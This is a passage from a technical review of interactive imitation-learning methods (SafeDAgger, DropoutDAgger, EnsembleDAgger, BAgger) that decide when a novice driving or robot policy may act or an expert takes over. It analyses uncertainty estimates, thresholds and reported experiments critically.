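SafeDAgger uses a single test to decide both who drives and which states the expert labels. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, start from the squared discrepancy between the two actions. If $o$ is the novice's camera image of state $s$, then

$$d(s) = \lVert \hat{\pi}(o) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2$$

The ideal rule lets the novice act when this number is small enough:

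$$c^*(s) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (novice acts)} & \text{if } d(s) \leq \tau \\ 0 \text{ (expert acts)} & \text{if } d(s) > \tau \end{cases}$$

Applying this rule directly requires the expert's action at every time step, which is expensive if the expert is human. Zhang and Cho therefore train a second neural network, the *safety classifier*, to predict the result from the camera image without asking the expert. For each of $N$ training examples, the expert's recorded action gives the correct answer $c^*_n$, and the classifier outputs a probability $p_n$ that the discrepancy is within the threshold. Training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction:

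$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ c^*_n \log p_n + (1-c^*_n)\log(1-p_n) \Big]$$

A confident wrong prediction makes this loss very large. The loss weights both kinds of error equally, although wrongly letting the novice drive is usually more dangerous than calling the expert unnecessarily.

The full procedure is:

1. The expert drives and collects two datasets, one for the novice and one reserved for the classifier.
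2. The novice learns by behaviour cloning from its own dataset. The classifier then learns from both datasets where this novice differs from the expert by more than $\tau$.
3. In each epoch, the combined system drives with what Zhang and Cho call the *safe strategy*: the novice acts if the classifier outputs 1, and the expert acts if it outputs 0.
4. Only the states with output 0 join the novice's dataset, labelled with the expert's actions.
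5. The novice retrains on its enlarged dataset. The classifier retrains on that dataset and its reserved one, because a better novice disagrees with the expert in different places.

The expert is already driving in the states that need labels, so a human expert would feel the car respond, unlike the drone pilot. However, Zhang and Cho used only a program as the expert.

Menda and colleagues later named the ideal rule SafeDAgger\* and used it in their experiments because they weren't trying to save queries. SafeDAgger\* compares the two actions directly, so it never misjudges the discrepancy, whereas SafeDAgger's classifier can. Experiments with SafeDAgger\* therefore test the discrepancy threshold but not the classifier.

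Zhang and Cho say that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if $\tau$ gradually rises. Once $\tau$ exceeds the discrepancy in every state, the novice always drives, as in DAgger with $\beta = 0$. The guarantee therefore depends on removing the safety check. The argument also has a gap, because if no state counts as unsafe, step 4 adds no new data, whereas DAgger would keep labelling everything. Zhang and Cho kept $\tau$ fixed in their experiments.

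### The TORCS experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that could read the car's position, heading and speed and the distances to other cars. It kept to its lane, changed lanes to pass slower cars, or braked. During data collection, the same program also drove 40 other cars as traffic. The novice was a neural network that received only a camera image, from which it produced a steering value between −1 and 1 and decided whether to brake.

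They set the threshold $\tau = 0.0025$. Because the discrepancy is squared, this allows a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full left-to-right range. They chose the value so that about a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe, and did not base it on crashes or distances to obstacles. After behaviour cloning, 77.70% of examples counted as safe.

SafeDAgger then added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples in three epochs. For DAgger, the expert labelled up to 390,000 images per epoch, and Zhang and Cho kept random samples of the same sizes. In the last epoch, DAgger used up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. If the expert labelled the full 390,000 images in every epoch, DAgger used about 17 times as many queries over all three.

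In testing, each car drove up to three laps on each test track, once with traffic and once without, and a run ended if the car left the track. Zhang and Cho counted completed laps and measured the damage per lap from bumping into other cars. The cloned novice did poorly alone but drove perfectly when the classifier could switch control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it.

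SafeDAgger's novices also improved faster than DAgger's, and after the third epoch the novice drove perfectly without the expert. The classifier called in the expert for a smaller share of the time with each epoch, and this share fell much faster than it did with DAgger. Zhang and Cho suggest that the selected examples work like a curriculum, with each epoch concentrating on situations that are hard for the current novice.

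The comparison gave both methods the same amount of training data by discarding at least 92% of DAgger's labels whenever DAgger collected the full 390,000. It shows that examples selected by the classifier are more useful for training than a random sample of the same size, but not how well DAgger would have done with all its expert's labels. "Perfect" also means at most 18 laps on three tracks, while the stated goal was to drive indefinitely without a crash. Zhang and Cho report no repeated training runs that would show how much the results vary.

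The best evidence for safety during training is a test in which the cloned novice drove with the classifier and the expert, because this combined system also collects the first new data. It drove without failure on tracks it hadn't seen. But Zhang and Cho don't report figures for crashes or damage during data collection itself. They also didn't test an expert that takes over at random for the same 7% to 11% of the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from calling the expert at the right moments.

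The expert could also take control instantly, up to 30 times a second, which no human can do. In one additional run, the classifier predicted the discrepancy a second ahead, and Zhang and Cho report a similar trend without giving figures. Frequent handovers are also a problem for human supervisors, and *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) later modified SafeDAgger to reduce them.

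### Disagreement is not the same as danger

Zhang and Cho conclude that SafeDAgger lets a novice learn "without any catastrophic experience". However, the classifier predicts only whether the novice and the expert disagree. If a slow car blocks the middle lane and both outer lanes are free, the expert may steer left and the novice right. The discrepancy is large, but either choice may be safe. If so, the takeover uses some of the expert's time but does no harm.

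The opposite error, counting an unsafe novice as safe, is more serious. In TORCS, the discrepancy test covered only steering, not braking. If a lorry stops ahead and there is no free lane, the expert brakes and steers straight. A novice that steers straight without braking has a discrepancy of zero, so it counts as safe even though it will hit the lorry.

The conference version of the paper, Zhang and Cho's *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, makes the underlying assumption explicit by comparing the classifier to a value function, which in reinforcement learning predicts the future reward from a given state. The two match if the reward is 1 when the novice acts exactly like the expert and 0 otherwise. But for driving, the paper defines the reward as 1 if there is no crash. A novice can avoid crashing while disagreeing with the expert, or crash through bad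 luck despite agreeing almost perfectly.

In practice, disagreement may still be a useful warning. From a sample of 20 images, Zhang and Cho judged that the classifier seemed to respond to other cars and to the start of sharp curves. Both could plausibly lead to an accident, and the expert's help there may explain why the combined system stayed on the track. How useful the warning is for other hazards depends on whether the classifier was trained on anything like them.

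At the start, the safety classifier has been trained only on the expert's driving. When the novice first drifts off course, the classifier has to assess states that were in neither network's training data, so covariate shift affects the safety check as well as the novice. Zhang and Cho expect the classifier to be more robust because it has extra training data and a simpler task than steering. The simpler task may well help, but the extra data come from the same expert on its usual paths, and the classifier works from image features computed by the novice's own network. If those features don't capture an unfamiliar obstacle, the steering and the safety check can both fail at once.

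Retraining corrects only some of these errors. If the classifier calls the expert unnecessarily, the procedure adds the state to the dataset with its true discrepancy, so the classifier can learn from it. If the classifier wrongly lets the novice drive, the procedure discards the state without labeling it, even if the car later drifts into a state that triggers a takeover. SafeDAgger\* avoids this problem by checking the expert's action every time, although Menda and colleagues argue that even then no single $\tau$ works both on an open road and near a wall.

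## DropoutDAgger: a probability threshold for letting the novice act (2017)

A limit on the discrepancy between the novice's action and the expert's does not account for how familiar the current state is to the novice. A network trained without examples of concrete barriers still outputs a steering angle when it encounters one, and that angle may be close to the expert's by luck. Menda and colleagues' DropoutDAgger samples several actions from the novice in each state and lets the novice act only if enough of them are close to the expert's action. The sampled actions should be close together in familiar states and spread out in unfamiliar ones, so fixed thresholds give the novice more freedom where it has plenty of data.

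### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of reading would help them predict the coin toss.

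The novice has high epistemic uncertainty if the lane-keeping car is half a metre off-centre and every recorded drive stayed within 20 centimetres of the centre. Labels from that position would reduce it. Rain that blurs the camera can cause aleatoric uncertainty, because the same image could come from a car slightly left or slightly right of centre, and the expert would steer differently in the two cases. Collecting more blurred images wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

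Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of sensors. A better sensor could remove it, as *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) notes for measurement noise, and an expert who knows the car's exact position may have none.

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for spotting unfamiliar states. Kendall and Gal note in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) that aleatoric uncertainty alone can't identify inputs unlike the training data.

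### Leaving dropout switched on

An ordinary network outputs one steering angle per image and doesn't indicate how much data supports it. *Dropout* is a common training technique that, for each training example, randomly sets each unit of the network to zero with some probability $d$, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn it off after training.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on at test time. Each pass through the network then turns off a different random set of units and gives a slightly different output for the same image. Running the image through $N$ times gives $N$ steering angles, with a mean and a spread. The angles should mostly agree where the training data determine the answer. This technique, *Monte Carlo dropout*, needs no change to a network already trained with dropout, and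 the passes can run in parallel.

Gal and Ghahramani also gave a theoretical argument for treating the spread as uncertainty. They showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. In their formula, a prediction's total variance is the variance across the passes plus a term for noise in the data.

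DropoutDAgger uses only the passes, so its spread covers the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Menda and colleagues write that the choice of $d$ should reflect both kinds of uncertainty, but all $N$ passes at a time step use the same observation. If that observation is misleading, they can all produce similar wrong actions. Only the comparison with the expert, who may have better information, can reveal the mistake.

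### The decision rule

At each time step, the combined system does the following:

1. The expert proposes an action $a_{\text{exp}}$.
2. The novice's network processes the current observation $N$ times with dropout on, which gives the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$.
3. A computer finds the share of these actions that lie within distance $\tau$ of the expert's:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\lVert a_{\text{exp}} - a_j \rVert \leq \tau\}$$

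4. If $\hat{p} \geq p$, the car executes the mean of all $N$ novice actions. Otherwise it executes the expert's action.

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The distance is not squared, unlike Zhang and Cho's discrepancy. As in DAgger, DropoutDAgger adds the expert's action to the dataset even when the novice acts.

The two invented cases below use $N = 10$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, with steering from −1 to 1. The expert steers at 0.10 in both, so a novice action counts as close if it lies between −0.20 and 0.40.

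| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Novice's ten actions | −0.25, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.45 | −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Share close to the expert's | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mean action | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Who acts | Novice | Expert |

In the unfamiliar state, the mean is 0.04 from the expert's action. If SafeDAgger\* took that mean as the novice's action, it would let the novice act. DropoutDAgger calls the expert because it checks the individual samples, whose average is close to the expert's action only by chance.

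Averaging can also let the novice act when it shouldn't, because the rule checks the individual sampled actions but not their mean, which the car executes. Suppose the expert steers straight, and six of the novice's ten sampled actions are at 0.2 and four are at 0.9. The share within the tolerance is 0.6, so the novice passes, but the car executes the mean, 0.48, which is well outside the tolerance. Gal and Ghahramani expect the outputs of a dropout network to form several clusters, so a lopsided sample like this one is possible.

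Ten draws also give only a rough estimate of the share. If the true share is 0.5, the expert should act, but about 38% of the time at least six of the ten actions will be close and the novice will act instead. If the true share is 0.7, the expert will act unnecessarily about 15% of the time. With 100 draws, the novice would act only about 3% of the time at a true share of 0.5. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes can give a reasonable estimate of the mean and spread, but a yes-or-no test needs more precision when the share is near the threshold. Menda and colleagues don't state how many draws they used.

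The network draws a new sample at every time step, so a borderline novice has repeated chances to take control. With a true share of 0.5 and ten draws per step, the novice acts in at least one of three steps about 76% of the time, but in all three only about 5% of the time.

Even an exact share of 0.6 would mean only that 60% of the thinned networks propose an action near the expert's, not that the novice has a 60% chance of being safe. Beside a wall, all ten actions may be within 0.3 of the expert's and still steer the car into it.

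### Between behaviour cloning and full novice control

Extreme settings of DropoutDAgger reproduce simpler methods:

| Setting | What happens | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 0$ | Novice's continuous actions practically never match the expert's exactly, so the expert always acts | Behaviour cloning |
| $p = 0$ | Any share passes, so the novice always acts and the expert only labels | DAgger with $\beta = 0$ |
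| $d = 0$ | All $N$ actions are identical, so the share is either 0 or 1 | SafeDAgger\* |

The first two rows are the extremes of exploitation and exploration. Lowering $\tau$ or raising $p$ shifts the rule towards exploitation.

Between the extremes, the spread adjusts how far the novice may differ from the expert. Assume a single steering action, a bell-shaped spread and a large number of draws. With $\tau = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, the rule then works out as follows:

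| Standard deviation of the novice's actions | Largest permitted gap between the novice's mean and the expert's action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.36 or more | Novice never acts |

As the sample scatters more widely, the permitted gap hardly changes at first, then shrinks quickly. For most of the range, DropoutDAgger therefore behaves like SafeDAgger\* with a slightly lower threshold, and the dropout matters much only when the scatter is wide.

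This helps near a wall only if states near walls are unfamiliar. In the EnsembleDAgger paper, Menda and colleagues assume they are unfamiliar because experts rarely go there. The assumption fails on a narrow mountain road where the expert always drives beside a drop. The novice has plenty of data there, so its sampled actions agree and it gets the largest permitted gap where an error is most dangerous.

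### A running robot and a car in a room

Menda and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated tasks. In one of them, HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run, using 20 sensor readings to set six numbers at each time step. The expert was a neural network that had already learned to run by reinforcement learning. The novice, a network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, was trained with $d = 0.05$ to copy the expert.

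In one version, the novice received the same readings as the expert. In the other, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 corrupted only the novice's readings. The experiment compared behaviour cloning, DAgger with a shrinking $\beta$, a novice that always acted, SafeDAgger\* and DropoutDAgger. Each score was an average over 50 runs, and behaviour cloning was the reference for safety.

With clean readings, only DropoutDAgger matched that reference. The other three interactive methods lost reward during data collection. DropoutDAgger's novice still learned about as fast as theirs, so its rule must have let the novice act often enough to produce useful data. Noise made every method's novice worse. It also lowered the combined system's reward for the other interactive methods, but not for DropoutDAgger.

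In the second task, a car moving at a fixed speed had to leave a room 100 metres square through a 20-metre exit. The expert was a program that knew the car's exact position and followed a path made of an arc, a straight line and another arc. The novice saw only 100 lidar readings of distance, spaced evenly around the car, and chose how fast to turn, up to 1 radian per second either way. Noise changed each true distance $x$ to $z_1 + (1 + z_2)x$, with random $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the simulator then limited the result to between 0 and 100 metres.

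Menda and colleagues list a noise level of 10 metres for both random terms. This is probably a slip for $z_2$, which multiplies a distance and so has no unit. Taken literally, it would turn most readings of a wall 50 metres away into either 0 or 100. In any case, the noise was severe and gave the expert a large advantage over the novice.

DropoutDAgger again matched behaviour cloning on safety, and SafeDAgger\* was just as safe on this task. DropoutDAgger had the best learning score. The evidence that DropoutDAgger is safer than SafeDAgger\* therefore comes only from the running robot.

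Even there, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Menda and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds and chose $\tau = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$ for DropoutDAgger but $\tau = 0.6$ for SafeDAgger\*. If the novice's sampled actions have a bell-shaped spread, DropoutDAgger lets the novice act only when its mean action is within 0.3 of the expert's, so its limit on the mean is at most half of SafeDAgger\*'s, however small the spread. Some of DropoutDAgger's advantage may come from this smaller radius. Running SafeDAgger\* at $\tau = 0.3$ would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

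### What the safety score can't show

The running robot could earn its usual reward by covering the usual distance, yet move in a way that would damage its joints or injure a bystander. The paper doesn't specify how the car earns reward, so it's unclear how heavily a collision counts.

An average also hides rare failures. If 49 runs earn 100 points each and one crashes and earns nothing, the average is 98, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Menda and colleagues don't report how many runs failed. Even if none of the 50 had, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, or one run in 17, at the 95% confidence level.

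Searching for good thresholds on a real car is also risky, because each trial of a threshold that turns out to be too loose endangers the car, and the score doesn't include that risk. In a simulator, an engineer can safely try a dozen combinations and discard those that perform badly.

Menda and colleagues also varied $\tau$ and $p$. Lowering $\tau$ or raising $p$ made the rule more conservative, and the novice then learned no better than under behaviour cloning. Every combination they plotted had a perfect safety score, so it remains unclear how loose the thresholds can get before safety suffers.

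Raising $d$ from 0.05 to 0.1 seemed to make learning less sensitive to $\tau$ and $p$. Menda and colleagues suggest choosing $d$ by the error it gives on held-out demonstrations. Those demonstrations follow the expert's usual paths, so this doesn't test whether the spread grows away from those paths.

### How far to trust the spread

DropoutDAgger keeps the dropout rate $d$ fixed as its dataset grows, which is awkward for estimating epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Gal and colleagues explain that this uncertainty should fall towards zero as data accumulate, and that the dropout rate has to fall with it. Their method, Concrete Dropout, learns the rate during training. On a simple linear problem with noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.

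Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the objection more sharply. Training minimises an average loss, and copying every example a hundred times leaves that average unchanged. With a fixed dropout rate, the best network and its spread therefore stay the same. They call their example somewhat contrived, but it means that the spread is no smaller after a hundred identical drives than after one. A fixed rate may then let the novice act too often in the first epochs, when it is most dangerous, or too rarely later on. Menda and colleagues suggest re-tuning the rate with Concrete Dropout at every epoch but leave this to future work.

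The rule also depends on the spread widening in unfamiliar states, and the evidence that it does is conflicting. Gal and Ghahramani trained large networks on a record of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict levels beyond the end of the record. The predictions were wrong. The spread grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, which have no upper limit on their output, but stayed bounded with tanh units, which level off.

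Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, got a different result with small ReLU networks. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout spread stayed roughly constant and was sometimes smaller where there were no data. In a two-dimensional test, it stayed constant over a hole in the data even though the predictions there were badly wrong.

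These were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments. But their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is much closer to the size of the novice in DropoutDAgger than the Mauna Loa networks were, with four or five layers of 1,024. If the spread is constant, the rule becomes a plain discrepancy test. At a standard deviation of 0.2, it lets the novice act whenever its mean action is within 0.25 of the expert's. The comparison with the expert still offers some protection, but the rule no longer adjusts for unfamiliar states.

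Training several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooling their predictions largely restored the wider spread in the gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 text, likewise reports that dropout gains little from extra samples and does worse than an ensemble of separately trained networks. Menda and colleagues switched to an ensemble in 2018. Dropout remained in use elsewhere, for instance in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning* (2019), although that method can also use an ensemble.

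### An expert action at every step

DropoutDAgger compares each sample with the expert's action, so it needs that action at every time step, including steps when the novice acts. Both experts in the experiments were programs that could provide it instantly.

The rule also needs a meaningful distance between actions, such as the difference between two steering angles. Button presses like "jump" and "left" in *Super Mario Bros.* have no measurable distance between them, and the paper applies the rule only to continuous actions. The meaning of $\tau$ depends on how many numbers make up an action. For the car in the room, a $\tau$ of 0.3 allowed a difference in turning rate of about 17 degrees per second. For the running robot, the same 0.3 limited the combined difference across six numbers, which allowed about 0.12 each if the novice was equally wrong on all of them.

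A human expert would have to keep steering even though the steering often had no effect on the car. The drone pilot of 2012 gave exaggerated labels under those conditions. In DropoutDAgger, an exaggerated label would enter the dataset as the correct answer and also shift the centre of the test for whether the novice may act.

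## EnsembleDAgger: doubt and disagreement as separate tests (2018 to 2026)

DropoutDAgger uses one number, the share of sampled actions near the expert's, to judge both whether the novice agrees with the expert and whether the state is familiar. EnsembleDAgger, by Menda and colleagues, uses a different test for each. It replaces dropout with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, and lets the novice act only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks agree with one another.

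### A mean and a variance from several networks

All the networks learn from the same dataset, but each starts from different random weights. In the recorded states, training pulls every network towards the expert's action. Far from the data nothing forces them to agree, so their different starting points tend to show. If network $k$ of $K$ proposes the steering action $a_k$, the novice's action and its doubt are the mean and the variance of the proposals:

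$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k - \bar{a})^2$$

To choose between ensembles and dropout, Menda and colleagues used each to fit the curve $\sin(\pi x) + 0.2\sin(4\pi x)$ from eight noise-free points, with a Gaussian process as the reference. Ten plain networks came visibly closer to the Gaussian process's pattern of uncertainty than a single network with 25% dropout. Each of the ten trained for 300 passes over the data, while the dropout network trained for 2,400. The ensemble therefore took 3,000 passes in total, so it is faster only if its networks train in parallel.

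They judged the match by eye, on only one curve. They also rescaled every method's spread to the same total before comparing, so the comparison can't show whether the spread has the right size, which a fixed threshold depends on.

A small ensemble also measures doubt only roughly. If the variance in some state, taken over all possible starting weights, is twice the threshold and the outputs are normally distributed, the measured variance will fall below the threshold about 36% of the time with five networks and about 17% with ten. Dropout draws new samples at every time step, but an ensemble stays the same until the next retraining. If five networks happen to agree in a dangerous state, the novice will pass the doubt test there every time until then.

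### Two tests, four states

The novice acts only if

$$\lVert \bar{a} - a_{\text{exp}} \rVert^2 \leq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \leq \chi$$

and otherwise the expert acts. The condition on $\tau$ is SafeDAgger\*'s discrepancy test, and the condition on $\chi$ is the *doubt test*.

The invented cases below use five networks and steering values from −1 to 1. With $\tau = 0.04$, the novice's mean action may differ from the expert's action by up to 0.2. With $\chi = 0.01$, the standard deviation of the five networks' actions may be at most 0.1.

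| | Middle of an empty lane | Middle of the lane, pothole the camera misses | Half a metre off-centre | Wheel beside a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks' actions | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 | −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Expert's action | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Discrepancy | 0.0025 (pass) | 0.2025 (fail) | 0.0025 (pass) | 0.49 (fail) |
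| Doubt | 0.0004 (pass) | 0.0004 (pass) | 0.232 (fail) | 0.108 (fail) |
| Who acts | Novice | Expert | Expert | Expert |

The discrepancy test alone would let the novice steer when the car is half a metre off-centre, as in the DropoutDAgger example, because its average action happens to be close to the expert's. One such action does no harm, but the next state will also be unfamiliar, and the average action there may be wrong. The doubt test alone would let the novice drive into the pothole, because the image shows a clear road and all five networks agree.

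Ideally the permitted gap would shrink steadily as doubt rises. Menda and colleagues tried a limit inversely proportional to doubt, but settled on two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret. As a result, the novice may differ from the expert by up to 0.2 at any level of doubt below $\chi$, and may not act at all when doubt is above $\chi$.

### From careful experts to risky unfamiliar states

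The doubt test contains no information about where the hazards are. Its claim to safety rests on a chain of assumptions:

1. Experts avoid failure states and rarely go near them.
2. States unlike those in the expert's data are therefore more likely to be close to failure.
3. The networks disagree more in unfamiliar states, so doubt can stand in for closeness to failure.
4. Staying near the expert's action keeps the probability of failure low, and the closer the danger, the nearer the novice has to stay.
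5. The permitted discrepancy should therefore fall as doubt rises.

The chain fails at a *bottleneck*, a place where the expert must pass close to danger to do the task, such as the mountain road beside a drop. Suppose the lane-keeping car, 1.5 metres wide, goes through a 1.9-metre toll lane on every drive, with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. The toll lane is familiar, so the novice passes the doubt test, which leaves only the discrepancy test, with a $\tau$ meant for the whole road. At 5 metres per second, a car pointing five degrees off course hits the side in about half a second. A $\tau$ strict enough for the toll lane would be too strict elsewhere, which is the problem the doubt test was supposed to solve.

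Menda and colleagues name bottlenecks as a limitation and leave them to future work. They expect the chain to hold where the expert keeps a margin of safety.

Data collection also weakens the second assumption. In each epoch, the car goes a little further from the expert's usual path, and the expert labels the states it reaches. The novice's doubt about those states falls as they become familiar, even though they are as close to the barrier as before. This need not be dangerous, because the novice should also steer better there by then. But low doubt is weaker evidence of a safe distance after ten epochs than after one.

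### The pendulum experiments

To see where each test lets the novice act, Menda and colleagues used a simulated pendulum that a motor has to hold upright. Its state consists of an angle and a speed of rotation, so every state can be plotted in two dimensions. The expert was a formula for the motor's torque, which was limited to between −1 and 1, too little to recover from every state. The states from which the expert can recover are its *basin of attraction*, and leaving that basin counts as a failure. This measures safety much better than reward does, because outside the basin the expert can't recover even if it takes over.

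The novice was an ensemble of ten networks. In the first experiment, the two tests had permitted sets of equal size, measured as a fraction of all states on a grid. This size grew by the same amount every epoch, and a search before each rollout found the values of $\chi$ and $\tau$ that produced it. Each test ran alone, from the same starting states.

The doubt test let the novice act only in states near the labelled ones. The novice controlled the pendulum up to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over and demonstrated what to do beyond it. No rollout entered a dangerous state in the three epochs shown. The discrepancy test let the novice act in states scattered across the state space, including dangerous ones where its action happened to match the expert's. It often stopped the novice near the expert's own paths, so the data were hardly more informative than those from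 behaviour cloning. The novice trained under the doubt test could stabilise the pendulum alone from a much larger set of states than the one trained under the discrepancy test.

Finding thresholds this way requires the expert's action at every grid point, including those where a real machine would already be beyond recovery. In a second experiment, Menda and colleagues therefore fixed the thresholds in advance, as an engineer would have to, and ran six-epoch training 30 times.

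| Test | What it allows | Failures during collection | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt, $\chi = 0.001$ | Standard deviation up to 0.03 | None | Best |
| Discrepancy, $\tau = 0.05$ | Gap up to 0.22 | Some | Worst |
| Discrepancy, $\tau = 0.1$ | Gap up to 0.32 | More | In between |

The permitted sets were many times larger under the discrepancy test than under the doubt test, so part of the difference in failures may come from how often the novice was allowed to act. A much smaller $\tau$ might have prevented failures too. But the size of the permitted set alone can't explain the difference in learning, because tightening $\tau$ made learning worse, whereas the doubt test gave the best learning with the smallest permitted set.

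How much do 30 clean repetitions prove? If a six-epoch run contains at least one failure with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent runs is $(1-p)^{30}$. This drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% per run. Counting all 180 rollouts separately gives a limit of 1.7% per rollout, which compounds to the same 9.5% over six epochs. Menda and colleagues would have needed 299 clean repetitions to bring the limit below 1% per run.

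The clean record also belongs to the doubt test alone. They didn't run the combined rule, the one they call EnsembleDAgger, on the pendulum.

### The trade-off on HalfCheetah

Menda and colleagues tested the combined rule on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner they had already used for DropoutDAgger. The novice was an ensemble of five small networks, and each of seven epochs added one rollout of at most 100 steps. They tried five values of $\chi$ from 0.02 to 0.5, five values of $\tau$ from 0.2 to 5, and five pairs in which $\tau$ was ten times $\chi$. They trained 100 times at each setting, then plotted the novice's score when it ran alone against the combined system's score, each summed over the seven epochs.

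Loosening a threshold generally improved the novice but worsened the combined system. For the same loss in the combined system's score, the doubt test produced a better novice than the discrepancy test. Using both tests raised the combined system's score every time, but it improved the novice for only one pair of thresholds ($\tau = 0.5$, $\chi = 0.05$), and only slightly.

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict notion of safety here. They take a high combined score as a sign that the runner avoids states one might call failures.

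Their claim that the combined rule is strictly more conservative must hold for a given novice, because any state that passes both tests passes each of them. After the first retraining, however, the different rules have collected different data and trained different novices, so the combined rule could in principle stop being the most conservative.

More recent evidence shows modest differences in the methods' final performance. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) tested several of them with the same budget of 20 expert demonstrations on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. Averaged over the ten settings, novices trained with EnsembleDAgger succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% for DropoutDAgger and 86.5% for SafeDAgger. Nearly all of SafeDAgger's shortfall comes from two settings with camera images, wiping a table and pushing a block. The study didn't measure failures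 during data collection.

### Does the doubt test save the expert any work?

EnsembleDAgger's decision rule needs the expert's action at every step, although Menda and colleagues remark that the expert "only needs to be queried if the doubt rule is satisfied". If the novice passes the doubt test, the discrepancy test compares its action with the expert's, and if it fails, the robot executes the expert's action. Their pseudocode requests the expert's action before running either test, and the surrounding DAgger loop stores it as a label at every step.

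The remark makes sense only if a query means asking for the expert's opinion while the novice drives, and the expert's own driving doesn't count as one. A human would still have to steer the whole time. Dropping the discrepancy test would save work, but the robot would then need the expert when the doubt test *fails*, which is the opposite of what the remark claims.

One way to save queries is to predict the discrepancy, as SafeDAgger does, but with a margin for unfamiliar states. Cronrath, Jorge and colleagues (2018), in *BAgger*, trained a second model to estimate the distance $\varepsilon(s)$ between the two actions in state $s$, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. The novice acts without any query if

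$$\hat{\mu}_\varepsilon(s) + 2\hat{\sigma}_\varepsilon(s) \leq \tau$$

where $\hat{\mu}_\varepsilon$ is the predicted distance and $\hat{\sigma}_\varepsilon$ its standard deviation. With $\tau = 0.15$ and a predicted distance of 0.05, the novice acts if the standard deviation is 0.04, since the total is 0.13. At 0.06 the total is 0.17, so the expert acts. A single threshold thus covers both kinds of warning.

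They tested it on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a new target each time, and on Hopper, in which a simple figure hops forward. They measured safety by the reward during training.

| Task | Method | Expert queries | Total reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | DAgger | 5,000 | −14,800 |
| Reacher | SafeDAgger | 1,656 | −46,700 |
| Reacher | BAgger | 1,872 | −800 |
| Hopper | DAgger | 25,355 | 98,400 |
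| Hopper | SafeDAgger | 9,980 | 100,200 |
| Hopper | BAgger | 8,293 | 110,900 |

On Reacher, BAgger lost far less reward than SafeDAgger but made 13% more queries. The gain on Hopper was small. Cronrath and colleagues attributed this to the task, because hopping repeats the same few states, while each new target in Reacher moves the arm into unfamiliar ones.

The error model has two weaknesses. It learns from states that the novice has just trained on, where the novice's error is lower than elsewhere. Like SafeDAgger's classifier, it also never learns from states where it wrongly left the novice in control. The margin of two standard deviations helps only if the model's uncertainty is high in those states.

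### Human drivers and a running total of uncertainty

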